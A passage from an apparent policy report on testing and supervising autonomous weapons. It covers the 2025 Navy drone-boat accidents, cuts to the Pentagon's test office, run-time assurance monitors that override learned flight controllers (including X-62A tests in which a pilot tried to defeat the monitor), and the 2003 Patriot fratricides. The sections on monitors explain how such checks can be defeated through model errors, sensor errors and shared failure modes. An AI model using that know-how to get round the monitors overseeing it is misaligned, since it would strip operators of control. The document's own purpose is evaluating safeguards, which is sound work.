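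The design can easily miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog, water and strong jamming. The eight conditions have 3,584 three-way combinations, and 32 flights can include at most 1,792 of them, so at least half remain untested. Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. If the drone fails on 5 per cent of foggy flights over water, there is a 90 per cent chance that both test flights in those conditions will succeed.

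Simulation covers much of what pairwise testing leaves out. If each simulated flight took a minute, 1,000 computers could fly every one of the 65,536 combinations 300 times in two weeks. But a simulator reproduces only what its designers know about and have modelled accurately. If the simulated jammer only drowns out satellite signals, but the enemy's jammer transmits false ones, millions of simulated flights will not show how the drone responds to a false position.

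Live flights can show whether a simulator is reliable. If it predicts a 2 per cent failure rate in fog but 6 of 60 live flights in fog fail, the prediction is probably wrong, because a true rate of 2 per cent would produce that many failures less than once in 500 such tests. A programme can use simulation to find where performance starts to drop, and then concentrate its live flights there.

Neither method helps with a condition missing from the list. A test team might vary weather, traffic and jamming but not think to test what the machine does if its autonomous mode turns on while another vehicle is towing it.

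### When combat differs from the trials

Even an accurate failure rate can mislead if the enemy changes how often difficult conditions occur. Suppose a drone fails on 0.1 per cent of flights in clear conditions and 5 per cent under jamming. Its overall failure rate depends on what share of its flights take place under jamming.

| | Trials | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| Flights under jamming | 5% | 60% |
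| Contribution of clear flights | 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% | 0.40 × 0.1% = 0.04% |
| Contribution of jammed flights | 0.05 × 5% = 0.25% | 0.60 × 5% = 3% |
| Overall failure rate | About 0.35% | About 3% |

The drone fails almost nine times as often in combat, although its hardware and software are the same. The directive requires tests to include possible enemy actions but does not specify in what share of tests. A programme could comply by including them in 5 per cent of its tests and then report an average failure rate of 0.35 per cent, which would be of little use to a commander facing constant jamming.

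Reporting a separate failure rate for each condition solves part of the problem, because commanders can then apply the rates to the conditions they expect. But if only 5 per cent of 2,000 trials take place under jamming, the rate for jammed flights is based on 100 trials. Five failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If testers flew half of the 2,000 trials under jamming and saw 50 failures, the range would narrow to about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent.

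Jamming can also block the order to stop. Suppose that the order reaches the drone on 99 per cent of clear flights but only 40 per cent of jammed ones. The drone would then fail and be impossible to stop on 0.15 per cent of flights in the trials and 1.8 per cent in combat. Multiplying the average failure rate in the trials by the average rate of lost stop orders would give only 0.014 per cent, less than a tenth of the true figure. That method treats the two problems as independent, but jamming makes both more likely.

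### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Three mishaps during tests of US Navy drone boats in 2025 show how hard it can be to stop a machine safely, even without an enemy. Two involved boats that were part of the Replicator programme or competing for similar work. The Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme, in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones within two years.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril, but the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that crews towed them to shore until nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software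 configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Idling is a reasonable safe state for one boat in open water, but it is less safe for 30 boats among other traffic, especially overnight. This behaviour would have passed a test that checked only whether a boat idles after a fault.

The June accident happened near Port Hueneme, California, before the test had begun. Katrina Manson describes it in the book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing several Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), made by BlackSea Technologies, out of a harbour. Their engines were in neutral and their autonomous modes were off, because the safety plan was to turn on autonomy only when the drones were far enough out to sea.

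An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. The drone's software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. It lurched forward while still tied to the towboat, repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and swung from side to side in front of the boat. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

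The drone then turned and drove quickly towards the overturned towboat, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of another towboat steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third crew pulled him out. The episode lasted three minutes, and the man escaped serious injury.

The captain could not take control of the drone. Someone on the dock could evidently send it commands, since one of them caused the accident, but Manson does not mention an attempt to shut it down from there. The rule about keeping 80 metres away may have made things worse. If the tow rope was shorter than that, the drone could not have obeyed the rule, and its attempts would have kept pulling on the towboat.

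In the directive's terms, one mistaken message allowed a drone to go from a locked state to an active one. A test of forbidden transitions could have included sending that message to a drone under tow, using an uncrewed towboat if possible.

After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the drones to block similar accidental commands and made the current operating mode easier to see. Rival companies agreed to start sharing safety lessons. L3Harris pointed out that the operator did not work for the company and defended its software. The button makes accidental activation less likely, but it would not help a captain whose boat was towing a drone that had already started moving on its own. The captain would need a portable stop control or a quick way to release the rope.

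In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters identified the builders as BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, so it is unclear why the moving boat did not avoid the stalled one or whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

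An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents told Jeans that both resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. This is compatible with Manson's account of a mistaken command in June, because a well-designed system should not let one mistaken command start a boat under tow. The Pentagon unit that had acquired technology for the tests then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris.

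Developers argue that failures like these are part of testing. Anduril, speaking about a different product, its Altius air drones, told Reuters that test failures were "a natural – and intentional – part" of improving its systems. That is a good reason to push a machine to its limits on a cleared range, but it does not excuse the June accident, which happened while people were close to a drone that was supposed to be inactive. Anduril also cited more than 2,000 flight hours for the Altius, but those hours are evidence of reliability only if the company also reports how many failures occurred in them.

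Manson writes that in 2025 the leaders of Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. A year later, the Navy confirmed that the GARC had taken part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). An exercise gives crews experience, but it does not replace an operational test that measures how often the boat fails and whether its operators can stop it.

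### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued Manual 5000.101 less than six months earlier. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended contractors' work there within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

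Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. According to tables from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, authorised posts fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office therefore went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four, even after the partial recovery in posts.

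The cuts do not explain the whole reduction in the oversight list. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes left the list because they had completed their tests, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. Even so, the fall was unusually large, as the list had remained between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years.

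GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The auditors did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would otherwise have caught. The evidence is mainly testimony from people whose office had lost most of its staff, although the figures for posts and programmes support their account.

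Several of the losses are directly relevant to autonomous weapons. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Staff reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. CBS News reported on a notice ending all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre. The institute managed the department's raw test data, and GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months. Reviewers would have needed such data to compare a new version of a drone with the old one.

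The case for the cuts rests partly on speed. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a thoroughly tested drone have to fight with what they have, which may be worse. But less testing reduces operational risk only if the new weapon works, and independent tests are one of the main ways to find out. Skipping a duplicate report could save time with little harm, but without test flights under jamming, faults would show up in combat instead of on the test range.

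Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Members of the House and Senate armed services committees complained in an August 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that the department had not provided an analysis to justify the cuts. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 had already required the department to request enough money for the office to fulfil its legal duties. Congress had also asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the department had not submitted it by May.

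### Testing capacity in 2026

The office's oversight is weakest for programmes that use the "middle tier of acquisition", a purchasing route meant to speed up programmes by letting them bypass some of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

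Section 3 of the directive still applies to an autonomous weapon that takes the faster route. The service that owns the weapon must test it, but the director's office might not review the plan or the results. In the case of the drone that gained a route from "engage" to "search", if the service that wanted the update also decided that it was too minor for a new operational test, there might be no independent tester to disagree.

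Frequent software updates would make even the programmes on the list hard to oversee. If each of the 173 programmes issued one update a month, the office would face 2,076 updates a year, or about 46 for each of its 45 civilian posts, some of which are administrative. It could examine only a small fraction closely and would have to rely on automated tests and the services' own reports for the rest.

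The department has been slow to modernise its testing rules. In December 2025, GAO recommended 13 changes to the department's policies, including involving testers in acquisition strategies and using more digital twins (detailed computer models of particular systems). The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Congress, the department had not carried out any of them by 12 August 2026. In June, the test office was still analysing how many staff it needed.

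By 31 July 2026, the department had also removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. Those reports had given outsiders the results of tests on major weapons, including failures, and the members of Congress asked for their return.

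## Automatic limits on AI-flown aircraft

Testers cannot try every situation that a learned flight controller might meet, and retraining can make their earlier results obsolete. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks a complex controller and can override it. Testers then have to show only that the monitor overrides every dangerous command in time, not that the controller never issues one. Unlike a flight termination system, the monitor is designed to keep the aircraft flying.

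### How a monitor overrides a controller

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide the control system into two parts. A "primary" controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, flies the mission. A separate mechanism filters its commands. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out the simplest version, which repeats these steps at short intervals:

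1. The primary controller proposes a command, such as "pitch down".
2. The monitor uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict its condition one interval later.
3. The monitor checks whether the aircraft could still recover from there by flying a prepared backup manoeuvre.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch replaces the command with the backup.

The third step is necessary because an aircraft can be within its limits but already unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

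The condition for safety is therefore stricter than obeying the limits now. Let A be the set of conditions that respect every limit, including position, speed and direction. Let φ(t, x) be the condition the aircraft reaches if it starts in condition x and flies the backup for t seconds. Then x is safe if

φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0.

The backup must be able to keep the aircraft within its limits at every moment of the flight, so the monitor must act while the backup still works. A computer can't simulate the backup forever, so the monitor checks that the aircraft would stay within its limits for a fixed time and end in a condition it can hold indefinitely. For a fixed-wing aircraft, that could be a level circle, although this is safe only until the fuel runs out.

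The monitor does not use the primary controller's internal workings, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. A controller that kept pushing against its limits would trigger the backup so often that the aircraft could not complete a mission.

### A worked example with a minimum altitude

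Suppose a drone must stay above 1,000 metres and is descending at 100 metres a second. Its backup is to level its wings and pull up, which accelerates it upward at 25 metres per second squared. With perfect sensors and no delay, the drone would lose 100² / (2 × 25) = 200 metres of height during the pull-up, so the monitor could wait until 1,200 metres to trigger the backup.

Now suppose that the altimeter may read up to 20 metres too high, the measured rate of descent may be up to 5 metres a second too low, and the drone takes one second to react and level its wings. The monitor has to assume the worst of each, so the altitude at which it must act becomes

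1,000 + 20 + (105 × 1) + 105² / (2 × 25) = 1,345.5 metres.

If the monitor waited until the altimeter read 1,200 metres, the drone could sink to about 855 metres. The controller might also steepen the dive during the one-second delay. If it could add 10 metres a second to the rate of descent in that time, the monitor would have to act at about 1,395 metres.

Speed has a larger effect, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the rate of descent. At 200 metres a second, with the same errors and no steepening, the monitor would have to act at about 2,070 metres.

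Because of these margins, a drone whose sensors happen to be exact leaves some usable height unused. It starts to recover at 1,345.5 metres and levels out at 1,045.5. Doubling every allowance would make the drone safer but would also make it break off many harmless dives.

### The F-16's ground collision system

F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, since 2014. It compares the path the aircraft would take in a recovery with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer. If that path would touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

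The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked its requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which seems backwards for a safety system, proved critical to the system's acceptance. Under "do no harm", the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, and the system must not start one during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part the system depends on has failed. Under "do not interfere", the system must not activate during landings, and the pilot must be able to turn it off.

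The designers also had to define a nuisance activation. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery that starts later than that does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. At 100 metres a second, the first drone would lose 150 metres of height in 1.5 seconds.

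Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of almost 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

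*Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so the lower count may be older. The laboratory states that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The dozen or so aircraft saved are strong evidence that run-time assurance works in practice, although these counts don't show how often the system pulled up needlessly or failed to act.

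Some of the design rules depend on having a pilot. When a sensor fails, Auto GCAS turns itself off and leaves a trained human in control. If the monitor on a drone did the same, it would leave the aircraft under an AI controller that is not trusted to fly unsupervised. A drone needs another response, such as flying home on a simple autopilot. Its designers also have to decide who may turn the monitor off.

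### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test machine-learning agents in dogfights under the Air Combat Evolution programme. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said that the first of these flights, in December 2022, was also the first time such agents had controlled a fighter's flight path (DefenseScoop, 2024).

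The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it first fought a crewed F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between AI agents, but never had to take over. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres before attacking nose to nose. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

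Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes them updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning. This pace would be reckless if safety depended only on fully testing each new version.

The agents also had to learn to fly safely. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. For the real flights, the team put fail-safes in place. The X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense.

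Public accounts of the dogfights give few details of the fail-safes, but *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) shows what such protection can include. The paper is a safety analysis for a related kind of test with a lead aircraft. It calls for a minimum and maximum altitude, clear weather, scenarios the team has planned and simulated in advance, and enough space for a safety pilot to recover either aircraft. It also counts the test aircraft's built-in "safety trips" as a second automatic switch behind the monitor.

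The lack of takeovers in 21 flights is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the zero-failure rule, it is consistent with a true takeover rate of up to 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation treats all the flights as trials of the same system, although the software kept changing. If an agent never approaches a limit, its flights also provide little evidence of whether the monitor would have stopped it.

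### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Later flights of the X-62A tested a monitor directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

Their monitor, called Guardrails, does not switch abruptly to a backup. It mixes the two commands:

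actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of room and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the jet away from a boundary on the map.

In one test, the monitor had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres). The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then descend below the lower one, but crossed neither. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across a boundary on the map, but the monitor kept it flying alongside. The boundary and altitude limits also held when the team combined them.

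The g-force limit held less well. Guardrails never commanded more than the permitted 4g, but the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The model also represented the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. Near the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

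The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Limits on pitch or on the angle at which the wings met the air might have prevented this, but the team had not set any. A monitor can enforce only the limits it is given, and enforcing one of them may push the aircraft towards a danger that no limit covers.

The tests are good evidence that such a monitor can resist a hostile controller on a real jet. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so tests by another team would be useful. A neural network might also find command sequences that a human would not try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a learned controller, and the monitor prevented violations of its limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

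### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. In June 2026 it approved two models for production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the service wants at least 500 by 2032.

The clearest public limit is on weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. The operator is also supposed to keep command of the aircraft "at all times", which depends on the radio link. Once the operator decides to release a weapon, the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters".

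The release does not list those parameters. If they describe one aircraft that the pilot has chosen, the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. If they describe an area, a time limit and a type of target, the drone would select targets itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon system. The release rules this out in principle, but in practice that depends on how the parameters are worded.

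The first missile test followed the stricter pattern. According to an Anduril executive quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the YFQ-44A's software received a target's track, an operator told the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". The operator was beyond line of sight. The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, after earlier flights with inert weapons to check that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

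The YFQ-44A's target existed only as data. This was a sensible way to test the chain of command without endangering anyone, but the shot could not show whether the aircraft would recognise a wrong target. These accounts of the missile tests also do not give a minimum altitude, a geographic boundary or the time an aircraft takes to obey an order to stop.

*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force has also demonstrated control of the drone from an F-22 in flight. A pilot in a fight has less attention to spare than an operator on the ground, so this arrangement relies more on the drone's automatic limits. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans to try the drones with crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

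On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A drone crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt, that the aircraft was a total loss, and that the autopilot had miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May with revised software.

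The same kind of error could defeat a run-time monitor. Suppose the monitor in the altitude example is programmed for a pull-up at 25 metres per second squared, but the drone is heavier than the weight set in its software and can manage only 15. The drone would then lose 367.5 metres of height during the pull-up instead of 220.5, and in the worst case it would sink 147 metres below its floor. Just after take-off, there may be too little height for any backup to work.

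Breaking Defense quotes Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich as saying that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The test flight exposed the fault without hurting anyone. But the Air Force approved production within weeks of the return to flight, so later tests may find faults in aircraft it is already building.

### Whether a monitor can recognise a lawful target

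Run-time assurance can keep an aircraft flown by a learned controller within safe limits on height, speed and position, if sensor errors stay within known bounds, the model of the aircraft is accurate enough and the backup controller works. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function of the system's state that must never fall below zero. For a minimum altitude of 1,000 metres, the function is the height in metres minus 1,000, but a function for whether a target is lawful is much harder to write.

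| Limit | What the monitor measures | Backup | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | Height and rate of descent | Pull up | Wrong terrain map or aircraft model |
| Boundary on the map | Position and direction | Turn away | Jammed or false position signals |
| Target the operator approved | Position and movement of the target | Withhold fire | Confusion with something nearby |
| Lawful target | Only indirect signs | Withhold fire | Facts that sensors cannot detect |

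The first argument for monitoring targets is that the backup is simpler than it is for flight. An aircraft has to keep flying while it recovers, but a drone that has not yet fired can usually just hold its fire. Designers can therefore make the monitor strict. It could enforce conditions that a computer can check, such as allowing attacks only in a certain area of open sea, only on ships that emit a particular military radar signal, and never within a set distance of a listed hospital.

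Defenders of such monitors can also argue that humans judge lawfulness from indirect signs, often badly. An automatic check against a current list of schools might have caught the alleged targeting error in the Iran war, which human checkers missed. On this view, a monitor is worth having if it prevents some of the unlawful attacks that people and learned software would otherwise make.

The objection is that these checks do not establish whether an attack is lawful. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object's use can make it a military target. A lorry carrying ammunition to the front may be a lawful target, while an identical lorry carrying flour to a bakery is not. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, even though they are still in uniform. Deciding whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive means weighing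 it against the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan.

Software can estimate some of these things from images, but its errors differ from an altimeter's. If engineers know that an altimeter is never wrong by more than 20 metres, they can add 20 metres to the margin. Requiring the recognition software to be 99 per cent confident instead of 90 gives no such guarantee, because it may misidentify an unfamiliar object with 99.9 per cent confidence. An enemy can also design decoys to cause such errors.

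A second recognition program, like a duplicated part in a flight termination system, helps much less if it shares causes of failure with the first. Suppose the first program mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a missile launcher, or 30 in 3,000. A second program with the same error rate, but independent errors, would miss 0.3 of those mistakes on average. If it also misidentified a third of the lorries that the first program got wrong, because both had learned from similar pictures, it would miss 10.

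Flight tests have produced less evidence on this question than on altitude or position. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not at the time integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The site that carries Rogoway's article has since reported that the X-62A used an infrared search pod to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy, but finding a jet in the sky is far easier than identifying what a lorry is carrying.

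Monitors can prevent many unlawful attacks, as their defenders argue, but the critics are right that checks on targets cannot be assured as well as checks on altitude. A target monitor's error rate is known only for the conditions in which it was tested, and it may rise when the enemy or the surroundings change.

The Air Force's policy for its new drones leaves the judgement about the target to a human. The monitor then has the easier task of checking that the object in the drone's sights is still the one the operator approved. Even this can become impossible when aircraft fly close together. If the drone can locate each aircraft only to within 50 metres, and the approved target passes within 80 metres of an airliner, the drone may confuse the two. It could not resolve the confusion after they separated, so the monitor would have to block the shot until the operator had identified the target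 again.

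## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the time left to intervene

A person can correct a machine's mistake about a target only if they have time to recognise the mistake and act. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, sometimes had a minute or less to do this. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

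Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more cluttered airspace where targets are easier to misidentify, and the Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army grew more confident in that mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

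### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado returning from Iraq just after it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry board concluded that much tighter criteria, based on the known Iraqi threat, would have been better.

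The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge through the IFF ("identification friend or foe") system, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) states that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and needed human approval for each shot. The British summary also describes the crew launching the missile. It calls the battery's operation "autonomous" in the sense that the battery was isolated from headquarters, not that software chose the targets. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

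The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF system.

A Patriot battery commander told FlightGlobal that crews could not engage an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor merely because its IFF was not working (*Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*). This safeguard also failed, because the software had labelled the Tornado a missile and the rules allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

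The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

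### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the pilot was warned that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi, and fired a missile at the battery. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) states that nobody was hurt.

Public accounts do not state what mode the battery was in, how it had classified the F-16, what its crew saw or how long they had to act. The case therefore cannot show whether the crew could have prevented a shootdown. The pilot, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, acted on an automatic warning and mistook an ally for an enemy. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software.

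### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders allowed batteries to stay in automatic mode but required their launchers to be on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to UPI (2003), one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had written home that avoiding Patriot missiles was among his main concerns. A Patriot battalion near Karbala detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile. Its tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the director meant only to prepare the launchers and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired automatically,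 killing White.

Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004) reconstructed what the crews saw, partly from unnamed Army sources. The display showed an enemy missile from Iraq that would land on one of the batteries, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had made the same mistake.

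*Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars positioned close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. Agreement between batteries was therefore weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, because the batteries may have been sharing an error.

According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, the system mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley instead describes the system as reporting a missile nearby that did not exist, and suggests that the Patriot missile's own seeker looked for that target and found the F/A-18. Better information was available in either case. An early-warning aircraft had tracked the F/A-18s as friendly, and Patriot operators could call up a track's speed, which would have helped them tell an aircraft from a missile. CNA found that the operator did not examine the track data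 before giving the order, and that the system fired a few seconds after the order.

### The timing condition

For supervision to prevent harm, four periods must add up to less than the time available:

N + U + C + E < H

N is the time people need to notice that something may be wrong, U the time to understand it, C the time to give a command, and E the time for the command to take effect. H is the time left to prevent the harm.

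The Patriot's operating mode determines what happens if the crew runs out of time to decide. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft by doing nothing. They still face a deadline because the target may be a real missile, which will hit them if they wait too long. In automatic mode, the system can fire if the crew does nothing.

The table applies the condition to the two shootdowns, with times in seconds. The minute for the Tornado and the "few seconds" before the F/A-18 launch are documented. The table uses 5 seconds for the "few seconds", and all other values are assumptions.

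| | Tornado, consulting headquarters through a relay | Tornado, consulting headquarters directly | F/A-18, stopping the launch | F/A-18, stopping the missile in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
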